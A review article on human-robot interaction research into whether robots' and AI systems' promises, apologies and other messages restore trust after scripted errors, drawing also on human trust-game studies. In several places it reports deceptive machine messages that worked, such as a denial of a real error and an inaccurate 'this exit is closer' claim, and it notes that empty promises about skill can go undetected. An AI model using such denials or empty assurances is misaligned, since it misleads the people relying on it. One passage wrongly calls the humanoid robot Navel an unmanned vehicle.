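# Promises by robots and AI systems to do better after a failure

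## What is a machine's promise to do better, and how is it studied?

After making a mistake, a robot or AI system can promise to do better, which is one kind of message meant to win back the user's confidence. Researchers in human-robot interaction have tested these promises in experiments since the mid-2010s, usually alongside apologies and other messages.

In a typical example, from Esterwood and Robert's *Do You Still Trust Me?* (2021), a robot in a virtual warehouse takes boxes from a pile and shows them one at a time to a human partner. The partner compares the serial number on each box with a number on a screen and accepts or rejects the box. On the third box the numbers don't match because the robot has picked the wrong one, and it says, "I'll do better next time and get the right box." Esterwood and Robert used the same wording in later work.

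### Trust, and what damages it

Most of these experiments use "trust" to mean a person's willingness to depend on another party whose failure could harm them. The idea comes from a 1995 paper on organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who added that the willingness must hold whether or not the person can monitor or control the other party. Some AI researchers prefer Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) adopts this definition. A person who expects a robot to perform well is usually willing to depend on it, but someone can expect a robot to lift a load safely and still refuse to stand under the load.

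How much people trust a machine depends largely on how trustworthy it seems to them. In these experiments, trustworthiness means the participant's judgement of the machine rather than a fact about it. Researchers split it into ability (skill at the task), integrity (honesty and consistency) and benevolence (concern for the person). The split matters because a promise could leave a participant thinking that the warehouse robot means well but still can't read a serial number.

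Reliance is a person's behaviour, such as following the machine's advice or accepting a box without checking it. People sometimes rely on a machine they distrust because they have no better option, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what they do. Reliability is how often the machine performs the task correctly. The warehouse robot picks seven correct boxes out of ten, a reliability of 70 per cent, regardless of what it says. Esterwood and Robert chose that figure because earlier research had found that automation improves performance only when its reliability exceeds 67 per cent.

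A trust violation is an event that lowers trust. It is competence-based if it shows a lack of skill and integrity-based if it shows dishonesty or bad faith. In a standard example, used by Kim and co-authors in 2004, an accountant files an incorrect tax return, which looks the same whether the accountant misunderstood the tax code or filed it wrongly on purpose. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, applied this distinction to a small humanoid robot that played a shooting game against each participant. The robot promised not to freeze the participant's spaceship and then froze it. With some participants it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and with others it cheered. *Trust violations due to error or choice* makes a similar distinction in a simulated military mission, where a guide leads the participant into danger and then says either that it failed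 to detect the threat or that it knowingly took the fastest route.

In their 2022 survey, *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, Esterwood and Robert list another type of trust violation, the violation of benevolence, which suggests ill will. They found no robot experiment that had explicitly examined it. Most errors in this literature are slips, so a promise to do better is a claim about skill. If the act were deliberate, the promise would have to be a claim about intentions, which are much harder to identify in a machine.

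### What a machine can say after an error

Trust repair is anything the offending party says or does after a failure to restore trust. The warehouse experiments use four scripted messages, each shortened to one sentence. Pareek and colleagues added another for AI systems, the update notice, which tells the user that the system itself has changed. In the table, the first four sample sentences are the warehouse robot's lines, and the last is a plain example of an update notice.

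| Message | Sample sentence | What it conveys | What could show it to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." | Regret for the error | Nothing in the robot's later picks |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." | The fault lies elsewhere | A record of the pick |
| Explanation | "I see, that was the wrong serial number." | Why the error happened | A record of the pick |
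| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box." | The next pick will be right | The next pick |
| Update notice | "I now run on an updated model." | Something in the system has changed | The system's version history |

In the last column, the promise is the only statement that can turn out false because of what the machine does next. A denial or an explanation is already true or false when the robot says it, and later box choices don't change that. An update notice raises hopes about the future, but it reports a change that has or hasn't already happened, so it can be true even if the new model picks the wrong box.

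Real scripts usually mix these types. One of the apologies in the spaceship game ends with a promise, "It won't happen again". *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) combines apology and promise in one message, and one of its long explanations also includes an assurance that the mistake won't recur. Pareek and colleagues had ChatGPT draft their messages, each of which opens by acknowledging that the participant's trust has fallen and closes by expressing hope that it will return. The warehouse "explanation" does little more than restate the error, where a fuller one might mention a badly calibrated sensor. Comparisons of "promises" with "apologies" across studies should therefore rely on the wording of the scripts more than on their labels.

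### Promises, forecasts and empty words

The definition of a promise varies slightly between papers. Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes promises as statements of commitment to good future performance. Esterwood's earlier papers with Robert describe them as assertions that convey good intentions, which is weaker. Someone can tell a friend they intend to arrive by noon without giving the friend any right to complain if they are late.

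A forecast of improvement is a statement of how well to expect the system to perform, and it commits nobody to anything. "This robot should now pick the right box about nine times in ten" is a forecast. One wrong box does not refute it, though a long run of them would. If the forecast is wrong, the speaker was mistaken, whereas a promisor (the party bound by a promise) who breaks it has let another person down and has to answer for it. The warehouse robot's sentence is worded as a commitment, but a listener who thinks of robots as mere machinery may well hear a prediction, and researchers cannot tell from a trust rating which one the participant heard.

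A promise to do better is broken if the speaker later fails in the way it promised not to. It is empty if nothing has changed that would make success more likely. An empty promise can still come true, either by luck or because the outcome was scripted. For example, the warehouse robot's promise is empty because the program sets in advance that the errors will happen at boxes 3, 6 and 9, but the robot still gets box 4 right.

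In the delivery-robot study, one version of the robot apologises after a wrong delivery and says "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." Another gives a reason to expect improvement, saying that a smudge on its cameras confused it, that a staff member has cleaned the lens, and that the mistake therefore won't recur. Within the story, the clean lens does make success more likely, though the robot could still make the mistake again if the lens got dirty.

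Update notices can be empty in the same way. Pareek and colleagues used a simulated AI with prearranged answers, so there was no model to update. They added a six-second pause after the notice to make the update seem real.

### The standard experiment

The design resembles older experiments on promises between people, such as the trust game, in which one player hands money to another who may or may not return it. Experiments with machines begin with a period of good performance, because participants need to have some trust in the machine before a failure can reduce it. In the warehouse experiment, this period is short. After a training round with one correct and one incorrect box, the robot gets its first two boxes right. Pareek and colleagues used a longer period, in which participants classified ten images with help from an AI that was 80 per cent accurate.

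The researchers then stage an error, scripted so that every participant sees the same failure at the same moment. In the warehouse task the error is a single wrong box, and in the image task it is a phase of ten images in which the AI's accuracy drops to 20 per cent and it makes blunders such as calling a rectangle a circle. After the error, the machine gives its message. The warehouse robot uses speech and on-screen text, and each participant gets only one kind of message, which the robot repeats after every error. Participants then complete more trials, and the researchers measure trust at some point during the process.

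Studies mostly measure trust with questionnaires, given at different times. In a 2022 warehouse experiment, reported in *Having the Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert asked participants three questions about trust just before each error and again just after the message, six times in all. Their 2021 experiment measured trustworthiness once, with nine questions after the tenth box, so the answers reflect three errors, three messages and every correct box in between. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust at the start, after a success, after a scripted failure, after an apology and after a short reflection, which separates the fall in trust from the recovery.

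Other measures record a choice. Pareek and colleagues mixed familiar shapes with invented ones that had names like "Pyrangle". Participants could not know whether the AI had named an invented shape correctly, so agreeing with it meant trusting it. In the spaceship game, participants later received power-ups they could use to blast asteroids for points or freeze the robot for 15 seconds. The designers made blasting more beneficial to the player, so a player who froze the robot was probably retaliating.

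The warehouse task is convenient, but it requires little trust. Participants can see both serial numbers and catch every wrong box. A wrong box wastes time and a chance to score, and in the 2021 experiment the points did not affect pay. The task therefore involves little vulnerability compared with the definition of trust the researchers start from. The simulator is still in use, and *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (Kim, Cha and Jo, 2026) describes a planned online experiment with it. Other settings are closer to real danger. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had a robot apologise or promise to do better in a simulated office evacuation.

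### Why one group hears nothing

Suppose participants rate their trust in a robot at 6 out of 7 before it makes an error and at 4 afterward. The robot promises to do better, picks a few correct boxes, and the rating rises to 5. The increase could come from the promise or from the correct picks. To find out, researchers need a control group that sees the same errors and the same correct picks from a robot that says nothing. If trust in the silent robot also rises to 5, the promise had no additional effect.

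The 2022 warehouse experiment needs such a group for another reason. Its second questionnaire comes after both the error and the message, so the change in one person's score combines the trust lost with any trust regained. Only a comparison with people who saw the error but got no message can separate the two. Esterwood and Robert therefore put 20 participants in each of five groups, one for each message and one for silence. They also compared the silent robot with a robot that never erred, to check that the errors lowered trust.

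Esterwood and Robert's 2021 experiment divided 164 participants among eight conditions, pairing each of four messages with either a humanoid robot or a mechanical arm. Every participant heard a message, so the experiment could compare promises with apologies but could not show whether either works better than silence. When Esterwood and Robert later pooled the field's results, they included only studies with a no-repair condition, which left 22 studies and 3,763 participants (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

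Silence is perhaps not a completely neutral baseline, because some people may see a robot that fails and says nothing as rude or unaware of its mistake. Adding a group that hears the robot make an irrelevant remark would help separate the effect of a promise's content from the effect of the robot speaking at all.

### Whether the machine keeps its word

Researchers script whether the machine keeps its promise. In the image task, accuracy returns to 80 per cent after the message in every group, so the AI that promised to improve does improve, and participants can see this from the familiar shapes. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Broken Promise?*, scripted a robot that promises and then fails again, which lowers trust in it. The spaceship game contains a broken promise and a kept one. The robot breaks its original promise in round 3, which is the violation. When it gets another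 power-up in round 8, it leaves the participant's ship alone, so the robots that had apologised with "It won't happen again" keep that promise.

A promise can also go untested if the experiment ends with the message or if participants fill in the questionnaire before the next trial. The trust rating then measures only the effect of the words. This is useful to know, but the rating doesn't show how much people trust a machine after seeing whether it kept its promise.

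In the warehouse script, the robot gets boxes 3, 6 and 9 of ten wrong, and after each error it promises to do better next time. The participant first rates the robot after box 3, before it has had a chance to improve. Boxes 4 and 5 are correct, so the robot has kept its promise if "next time" means only the next box. If the participant took the promise to mean "from now on", the robot breaks it at box 6. By the third promise, the participant has seen each of the first two followed by an error three boxes later. An average of the three ratings would therefore mix a response to a new promise with responses to a promise that had already been followed by errors.

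## What happens when people promise to do better?

Much of the research on robot promises builds on an experiment about promises between people. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a trust game. In each round, participants started with $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If they passed it, it tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to send back. If the partner returned $9, both players came out ahead, but if the partner returned nothing, the participant lost the $6. Afterward, the researchers drew one round at random and paid participants their earnings from it.

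The researchers invented the partner and scripted its choices so that every participant saw it return nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Participants who kept their money still learned what the partner would have returned. Everyone therefore had the same evidence about the partner's behaviour, and the groups differed only in the handwritten notes they received.

The notes followed a 2 × 2 × 2 design, with eight groups of 30 to 39 people. Before rounds 1 and 2, half the participants received false assurances, which the researchers call deception. Before round 3, participants received a promise, an apology, both or neither. In the promise, the partner gave its word and wrote, "I will always return $9 every round, including the last one." In the apology, the partner admitted it had "really screwed up" and expressed regret, but made no commitment.

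### How long the effect lasts

Among participants who had received no false assurances, the promise raised the probability of passing the money in round 3 by 58 percentage points compared with receiving no note. The difference shrank to 35 points in round 4, 15 points in round 5, and 7 points in round 6, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers' fitted curve flattens out at a long-run difference of zero, with a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way. This long-run figure is a projection beyond the rounds people played.

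The advantage disappeared because people who had received no promise saw the partner return $9 several times and began to pass their money too. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a promise signals an intention to change, and that after a few rounds the partner's actions signal the same thing. The promise sped up the recovery but didn't change the final level of trust. Over rounds 3 to 6, a person who read the promise passed the money about once more than a person who read nothing, and each extra pass earned that person $9 instead of $6.

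Some of the round 3 effect may be luck. The group that later received the promise had already passed more often in round 2, by 13 points. Subtracting this difference still leaves an effect of 45 points.

The participants' ratings of the partner followed a slightly different pattern from their willingness to rely on it by passing money. After the last round, people who had received the promise gave the partner an average rating of 4.77 out of 7 for trust, integrity, honesty and reliability, compared with 3.48 among people who had received no note. Both groups had seen the same seven replies, but only the first had seen the partner keep a promise through the last round. The promise may have led people to see the later returns as evidence of honesty as well as generosity.

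Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also made recovery unusually easy, because people who refused to pass could still watch the partner reform. Someone who stops lending money to a friend doesn't usually find out whether the friend would now repay it. There, a promise that wins one more chance could affect the long-run outcome, because without that chance the lender wouldn't see the friend's better behaviour.

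### A promise after broken promises

The false assurances were promises. Before round 1 the partner offered to return $12 if the participant passed the money, and then returned nothing. Before round 2 it wrote, "I'll really return $12 this time," and again returned nothing. The round 2 note is a promise to do better after a failure, much like the warehouse robot's. People who received it were 35 percentage points more likely to pass in round 2 than people who received no notes.

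When the partner promised again before round 3, its two earlier broken promises cut the new promise's effect by 51 percentage points, to only about 7. The table shows how the effect changed, in percentage points. The middle column adds the effect of a promise to the researchers' estimate of how much the earlier broken promises changed it.

| Round | Effect of a promise, with no earlier broken promises | Effect of a promise after two broken promises | Effect of two broken promises, with no later message |
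|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +58 | +7 | 0 |
| 4 | +35 | +12 | −15 |
| 5 | +15 | +11 | −30 |
| 6 | +7 | +10 | −36 |
| Long run | 0 | +8 | −37 |

The last column compares people who received the false assurances with people who received no notes. In round 3 both groups passed equally often, because two rounds of getting nothing back had discouraged everyone. They differed only afterwards, when the people who had received no notes responded to the $9 returns and the people who had received false assurances held back. The lasting damage from the broken promises was that later good behaviour had less effect.

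Part of that damage may come from resentment at losing money rather than at being lied to. The round 2 note persuaded more people to pass, so more of them had money taken, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two kinds of resentment. It also cannot distinguish a lie from a promise that the partner meant but failed to keep. Nothing prevented the partner from returning $12, so participants had little reason to think of an innocent explanation.

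The partner never broke the promise it made before round 3. Schweitzer and colleagues suspected that another violation after trust had recovered might do far more harm than the original one, but they did not test this.

### What a promise adds to an apology

An apology alone had almost no effect. It raised passing by 6 points in round 3, which could easily be chance. This comparison is slightly less reliable than the one for promises because the researchers ran the two apology-only groups later. They note that the apology lacked an explanation, an offer of compensation and a request for forgiveness, any of which might have helped.

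Still, the result raises doubts about earlier evidence that apologies work, because many apologies contain a promise. In the 2004 study of the accountant and the incorrect tax return, for example, the apology included a statement that such an incident would not happen again. Some of the benefit that researchers credited to saying sorry may have come from that statement.

Tomlinson (2012), in *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust*, also separated the two messages in a trust game and examined why promises help. The explanation was interactional justice, organisational researchers' term for a person's sense that someone has treated them courteously and candidly. Once Tomlinson took this into account, the promise had no further connection with trust. A promise may therefore work partly as a gesture of respect, apart from any information it gives about what the speaker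 will do.

When promise-breakers choose their own words, they usually combine promises with apologies. In *Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies*, Schniter, Sheremeta and Sznycer (2013) had 229 pairs play a game in which one player, the trustee, promised to return a certain amount if the other invested. Among the trustees who received an investment, 36 (18.8 per cent) returned less than they had promised. The researchers then announced an unexpected second game and let the trustees send a message first. Promise-breakers tended to apologise and promise more than before.

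The apologies seem to have mattered more than the bigger promises. *Predictable and predictive emotions* (Schniter and Sheremeta, 2014), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that investors were more likely to invest again if the trustee had sent a message or apologised, while the size of the new promise made no significant difference. This looks like the reverse of what Schweitzer and colleagues found, but the second game required every trustee to state a promised amount, so making a promise did not set anyone apart, while apologising was optional. The finding is also only a correlation, since trustees who chose to apologise may have differed in other ways, and the analysis includes investors whose partners had kept their promises.

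### Printed promises and personal ones

A promise also seems to lose force when someone else has written it. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) let one player write a free-form message to another before a game of trust. In *Broken Promises* (2008), they replaced that message with a choice between a blank sheet and a printed one that read "I promise to choose Roll."

In this game, if player A opts out, both players get $5. If A opts in, player B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling always gives B $10, and it gives A $12 unless the die shows a one, in which case A gets nothing. Rolling therefore costs B $4 and gives A $10 on average.

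After a promise in B's own words, 22 of 24 A players (92 per cent) opted in. After the printed promise, 23 of 41 (56 per cent) did, the same rate as among pairs who could not communicate. The B players who sent printed promises were not much less honest. They chose to roll 61 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for those who wrote their own, and that difference could be due to chance.

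One likely reason is that the printed promise was too easy to send. Of the 48 B players who had the option, 41 used it, so A learned very little about the sender from receiving one. With free-form messages, only 24 of 42 B players made a promise, and they had to think of it themselves. Players with the printed version also read in their instructions that the promise was not binding, which may have weakened it further. The warehouse robot's stock sentence resembles the printed promise. The promise in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment was just as scripted, but it was handwritten and appeared to come from the partner.

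Charness and Dufwenberg also asked why anyone would give up $4 to keep a promise that nobody could enforce. One theory is that people feel guilty about disappointing others, in proportion to how much the others expected. Suppose B thinks A puts the probability that B will roll at *t*. A then expects to receive $10 × *t*, and B's guilt at taking the $14 is equivalent to losing *g* × $10 × *t*, where *g* measures how sensitive B is to guilt. B will roll if this exceeds the $4 gained by not rolling. If *g* is 0.5, the guilt is equivalent to losing $2.50 when *t* is 50 per cent, which is too little to make B roll, and $4.50 when *t* is 90 per cent, which is enough. On this theory, a promise makes B more likely to roll because it raises A's expectations.

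The evidence for this theory is reasonable but mixed. In the free-message version, B players who rolled guessed on average that A players had put the chance of rolling at 73 per cent, while those who took the money guessed 45 per cent. With printed promises, the guesses were closer, at 59 and 51 per cent. But people often assume that others think as they do, so B players who planned to roll may have supposed that everyone expected it. People probably also keep promises partly because they dislike lying, whatever the other person believes.

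### Lack of skill and bad faith

In all these games, the partner who fails does so by choice. Research on customer service is closer to the case of a robot that picks the wrong box, because companies often fail through incompetence. In *Trust Recovery Following a Double Deviation*, Basso and Pizzutti studied customers whose complaint about a failure had also gone badly. In one experiment, 163 business students read about a hotel guest who arrived to find no room available. In one version, the clerk had not known how to handle bookings (a competence failure). In the other, the hotel had given its vacant rooms to a group without reservations to keep occupancy high (an integrity failure). The hotel then sent a promise, an apology or neither, and the students rated their trust in it from 1 to 7.

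| Hotel's message | Trust after a competence failure | Trust after an integrity failure |
|---|---|---|
| Promise that it will not happen again | 5.17 | 4.18 |
| Apology | 3.33 | 4.45 |
| Neither | 2.65 | 2.96 |

The promise worked better when the hotel had been incompetent, and the apology when it had behaved badly. After an integrity failure, a promise still worked better than saying nothing, which fits with its strong effect in the trust game, where the partner had kept the money.

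In another of Basso and Pizzutti's experiments, 132 people who worked in retail read one of several letters from the hotel. The control letter acknowledged the failure and gave the hotel's new telephone number, to test whether any contact at all would help. Trust averaged 3.15 after this letter and 4.55 after the promise. An offer of half price on the next stay did no better than the control letter, at 3.19. The promise worked by making the hotel seem more competent, while its effect on perceived integrity was not statistically significant.

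However, the hotel announced that it had modified its procedures before promising that the failure would not recur, so its message combined a promise with something close to an update notice. The new procedures may have improved readers' view of the hotel's competence, and the experiments cannot show how well a promise alone would have worked. They also measured trust immediately after the message, and readers never learned whether the hotel kept its promise. Basso and Pizzutti advise companies to fix the underlying problem before making a promise, because otherwise "the promise will be a deception".

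### Promising an act and promising a skill

The partner in Schweitzer and colleagues' game could keep the promise simply by choosing to. Once a participant passed the $6, the partner had $18 and could return half of it. Participants seem to have understood this, because they passed less often when the researchers announced the final round, in which the partner had less reason to be generous. Reading serial numbers depends on ability, so nobody would expect a robot to get worse at it on the last box.

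People are fairly good at keeping promises of this kind. In *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, Krupka, Leider and Jiang found that most participants in a trust-based game made promises and largely kept them, even at a cost to themselves. Machines, however, usually fail because they lack ability, and willingness alone won't correct that.

In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, player B can promise to roll a die, because B controls that action. B cannot guarantee A the $12, because one roll in six comes up a one, so an A player who ends up with nothing may have had a partner who kept the promise. Similarly, a music student can promise to practise every day but cannot guarantee a performance without wrong notes. The warehouse robot's promise to "get the right box" is about a result rather than an action. A promise to scan each serial number twice, if the robot were able to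 do that, would be closer to B's.

The difference also affects how quickly people can judge by actions instead of words. In the trust game, people who had heard no promise needed to see about three returns of $9 before they trusted their partner as much as people who had heard one. A return of $9 after two rounds of nothing is strong evidence, because a partner who still meant to keep everything would be unlikely to send it. A robot picking the correct box is much weaker evidence. Suppose a robot makes errors at random and picks correctly 70 per cent of the time, and a repair would raise this to 90 per cent. An observer who initially puts the chance of a repair at 50 per cent should raise that only to 56 per cent after one correct pick, and to 78 per cent after five in a row, because an unrepaired robot would usually be right too. An empty promise about skill could therefore go undetected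 for longer than one about money.

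## Does a robot's promise restore trust before it has been broken?

Right after a robot promises to do better, the listener has seen it fail but has not yet seen whether it will improve. The most direct test of a promise's effect at this point is a simulated evacuation that Robinette and colleagues ran in 2015. They compared a promise, made without an apology or explanation, with silence, and recorded what people did before they could find out whether the robot would keep its word.

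Participants, who earned $2 each through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, followed a small guide robot through a virtual office. The robot led some of them straight to a meeting room. It first led the others into a different room, around it and back out. Then a fire alarm sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit, go to a marked exit about the same distance away, or return to the main entrance.

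Only 24 per cent of people the robot had led on a detour followed it in the emergency, compared with 71 per cent of those it had led directly.

### "Next time" and "this time"

Some of the robots that took the detour displayed a message in a speech bubble. One group saw "I promise to be a better guide next time" when the robot reached the meeting room. Another saw "I promise to be a better guide this time" after the alarm sounded. Other groups saw an apology at one of those two moments, an empty bubble after the alarm, or a claim that the robot's exit was closer.

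| Route to the meeting room | Message | When it appeared | People who followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | – | 40 of 56 (71%) |
| Detour | None | – | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Detour | Promise, "next time" | On arrival | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Detour | Apology | On arrival | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Detour | Empty bubble | After the alarm | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Detour | Promise, "this time" | After the alarm | 26 of 33 (79%) |
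| Detour | Apology | After the alarm | 21 of 34 (62%) |
| Detour | "This exit is closer." | After the alarm | 30 of 41 (73%) |

Robinette and colleagues reported the percentages in the top two rows. The counts for the other groups are derived from the paper's group sizes and significance tests, and from the total of 170 people who followed the robot.

The "next time" promise did not significantly increase the number of people who followed the robot (p = 0.144), and it did no better than an empty speech bubble. After the "this time" promise, people followed the robot about as often as they followed one that had never taken a detour. The difference between the two promises is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). If the promises worked equally well, a gap this large would appear about three times in a thousand. But only 25 people saw the "next time" promise, so the experiment could easily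 have missed a modest benefit.

Robinette and colleagues had predicted that timing would make no difference. They conjecture that it mattered because a promise about "next time" commits the robot to very little, since next time may never come, while a promise about "this time" concerns a choice the person is making now.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed both the wording and the timing of the promise. The apologies are a rough test of timing alone, because their wording barely changed. The share of people who followed the robot was 41 per cent with the early apology and 62 per cent with the late one, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

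The late messages may have persuaded people without repairing their trust. When the robot's message was "This exit is closer", 73 per cent of people followed the robot, although the message did not mention the detour or suggest that its guidance had improved. The claim was also inaccurate, since the marked exit was about equally near. Someone with 30 seconds to leave a burning building may act on the latest relevant thing they have read. If so, the "this time" promise worked partly because it gave people a timely reason to follow the robot, and a different reason might have worked equally well.

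The researchers also excluded the 29 per cent of participants who, after the evacuation, failed to pick the robot's message from a list of nine descriptions, which left 319. People who had seen no message had nothing to forget, so the exclusions must have come mostly from the groups that saw one. Those groups ended up with between 25 and 41 people, compared with 56 and 58 in the two groups without a message. The results therefore describe people who noticed what the robot wrote, and the effect on everyone who was shown a message was probably smaller. The memory test may also have biased the results in the robot's favour, since people who had followed it had more reason to remember its message.

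A designer who relied on later summaries of this experiment could get the timing backwards. Esterwood and Robert's 2022 review cites it as evidence that promises made promptly after a failure work better than delayed ones, but in fact the delayed promises worked better. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports this correctly. Robinette and colleagues advise that the robot wait and address its mistake when the person next has to decide whether to trust it.

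That advice matters most when time passes between the failure and the next decision. In the warehouse experiments, the next box arrives moments after the promise, so a promise about next time applies almost immediately.

### Kinder, but no more able

The evacuation shows that a promise can change what people do, but it doesn't show whether a promise changes their beliefs about the robot. In *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs*, Esterwood, Ali and colleagues (2023) studied those beliefs in a driving simulator. Twenty participants each supervised two unmanned ground vehicles, which drove themselves and asked a person to take over when they met an obstacle. Participants watched the vehicles' camera feeds while playing a simple game for points. They earned $25 plus a bonus of up to $15, based partly on how little time the vehicles spent waiting for help.

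Each vehicle made one mistake, stopping where there was no obstacle and failing to ask for a takeover. It then told half the participants, "I promise I'll ask for help when I need it next time," and said nothing to the other half. Neither vehicle erred again, so no promise could be broken. Nesset and colleagues, by contrast, scripted their robot to fail repeatedly, so it could break its promises. Participants rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at the end.

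| Judgement of the vehicles | Effect of the promise compared with silence | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | +0.06 | −0.77 to 0.89 | 0.887 |
| Integrity | +0.33 | −0.86 to 1.52 | 0.583 |
| Benevolence | +1.37 | 0.64 to 2.10 | below 0.01 |
| Overall trustworthiness | +0.59 | −0.02 to 1.21 | 0.059 |

The overall effect falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is a misleading summary because it is the average of the three effects above it, and benevolence accounts for nearly four-fifths of their total. The promise mainly made the vehicles seem to care more about the participant.

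It makes sense that participants thought better of the vehicle's intentions but not of its driving, given what it promised. A vehicle that promises to ask for help sounds concerned about the person supervising it. But this one had stopped on a clear road, and its promise gave no reason to think it had become better at telling a clear road from a blocked one.

By contrast, the hotel's promise in Basso and Pizzutti's experiments worked by making the hotel seem more competent. But the hotel had also announced new procedures, while the vehicle reported no change.

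A gain in perceived benevolence alone does little to help someone decide how closely to watch the camera feed. An unexpected stop wastes the same time and money whether or not the vehicle seems kind. If participants watched the vehicle less carefully because it seemed kind, the promise would have increased the losses from the next failure. Esterwood and colleagues did not report whether this happened. They measured trustworthiness and inferred that trust would follow, which is reasonable for a partner who fails through ill will but less so for one who fails through lack of skill.

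The finding that perceived ability did not change is also weaker than it looks. Each group had only ten people, so the confidence interval includes a gain in perceived ability more than half as large as the gain in benevolence. People's answers to the ability questions were also less consistent with one another than their answers to the benevolence questions (0.60 versus 0.85, where 1 is perfect consistency), which makes a real change in perceived ability harder to detect.

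Esterwood and Robert found a similar pattern in their 2021 warehouse experiment with 164 participants. Ratings of the robot's ability did not differ significantly across the apology, denial, explanation and promise. Promises produced the highest benevolence ratings, which were significantly higher than those for explanations (p = 0.028) and denials (p < 0.005) but not those for apologies. Explanations produced the highest integrity ratings.

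However, these ratings came after three errors, and the experiment had no silent group. At most, it suggests that a robot can keep some of its reputation for caring while still making mistakes.

The robot's body may also matter. Participants rated a mechanical arm's integrity higher when it made the promise than when it gave any other message, but they rated a humanoid robot's integrity lowest when it made the same promise. The overall interaction between body and message was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the individual comparisons behind it were not.

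### Does it take a promise to seem kind?

The vehicle experiment compared a promise only with silence, so another considerate remark might have worked equally well. *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, provides some evidence for this.

Guo had 40 people build figures out of blocks while following spoken instructions from a teammate. Half had a human teammate who was working with the researcher, and half had a humanoid robot called Navel. Participants couldn't see the target figure, so they had to rely on the instructions.

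The instructions were correct in round 1. In round 2 the teammate gave a wrong one and afterwards admitted misreading the figure. Participants then rated their trust, before any apology. The teammate next apologised, explained the mistake in detail and said "I'll be more careful in the next round." Round 3 went perfectly, and participants rated their trust again.

| Average rating | Teammate | After correct round 1 | After the error and admission | After the apology, promise and correct round 3 |
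|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Competence | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Willingness to depend | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |
| Willingness to depend | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |

The benevolence rating of the robot, an unmanned vehicle, rose by more than a point after it made a mistake and admitted it, before it had promised anything. Greater familiarity with the robot may explain some of the rise, but the human teammate's rating did not rise at that stage. Participants may have found an admission of fault more surprisingly courteous from a robot than from a person. If so, the robot's higher benevolence rating may have had little to do with its promise.

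Competence ratings changed in almost the same way for both teammates, falling by nearly two points and then recovering most of the loss. The promise probably contributed little to the recovery, which came after a round of correct instructions. The ratings would presumably have risen without it, but it is unclear by how much because Guo had no group in which the teammate returned to good performance without a message.

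Guo concludes that willingness to depend recovered less for the robot than for the human. It rose by about 0.6 points for the robot and 1.35 for the human. But the robot's score had also fallen much less, which left less to recover, and unlike the human's, it ended slightly above where it started. People were more willing to depend on the human both at the beginning and at the end.

The promise "I'll be more careful" is unusual because it commits the teammate to an effort rather than a result. That makes it safer to make than the warehouse robot's promise, but it gives the builder less assurance.

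### Other tests of a promise alone

Esterwood and Robert's 2022 review covered 22 experiments on robot trust repair, and only three of them tested a promise on its own. One was the evacuation experiment. In another, by Reig and colleagues, people watched a robot drop or misplace a package, and a promise repaired trust. In the third, a robot in a simulated military reconnaissance mission promised to learn from its mistakes, but this did not repair trust.

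These results conflict, but the tasks are very different. Esterwood and Robert suggest that the seriousness of a failure may explain some of the disagreement across the field, and misjudging a threat is more serious than dropping a package. The promises also differ. A robot can show that it has stopped dropping packages by carrying the next few safely, but people can't observe the learning that a robot promises, and its results may take many trials to appear.

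In a newer experiment, people helped a robot through a maze in which it made mistakes at fixed points. Romeo, Torre and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* that the robot repaired trust by promising to be better, by justifying the mistake, and by denying it. The result for denial shows that a robot can repair trust without being honest.

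Romeo and colleagues also measured trust through both a game and questionnaires, which gave conflicting results about the robot's voice. In the game, people trusted a robot with an advanced synthetic voice more than one with the standard robot voice, but in the questionnaires they indicated the opposite. This is a reason for caution about experiments that rely on ratings alone, including the one with unmanned vehicles. A promise had its largest effect in the evacuation experiment, which measured behaviour.

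### Promises combined with other messages

A promise combined with an apology or explanation may contribute nothing even if the message restores trust. A failed message shows at least that adding the promise was not enough. Esterwood and colleagues cite one such failure from *Comfort or Promise?* (Feng and Tan, 2022), an experiment on intelligent vehicles in which an explanation combined with a promise did not restore trust.

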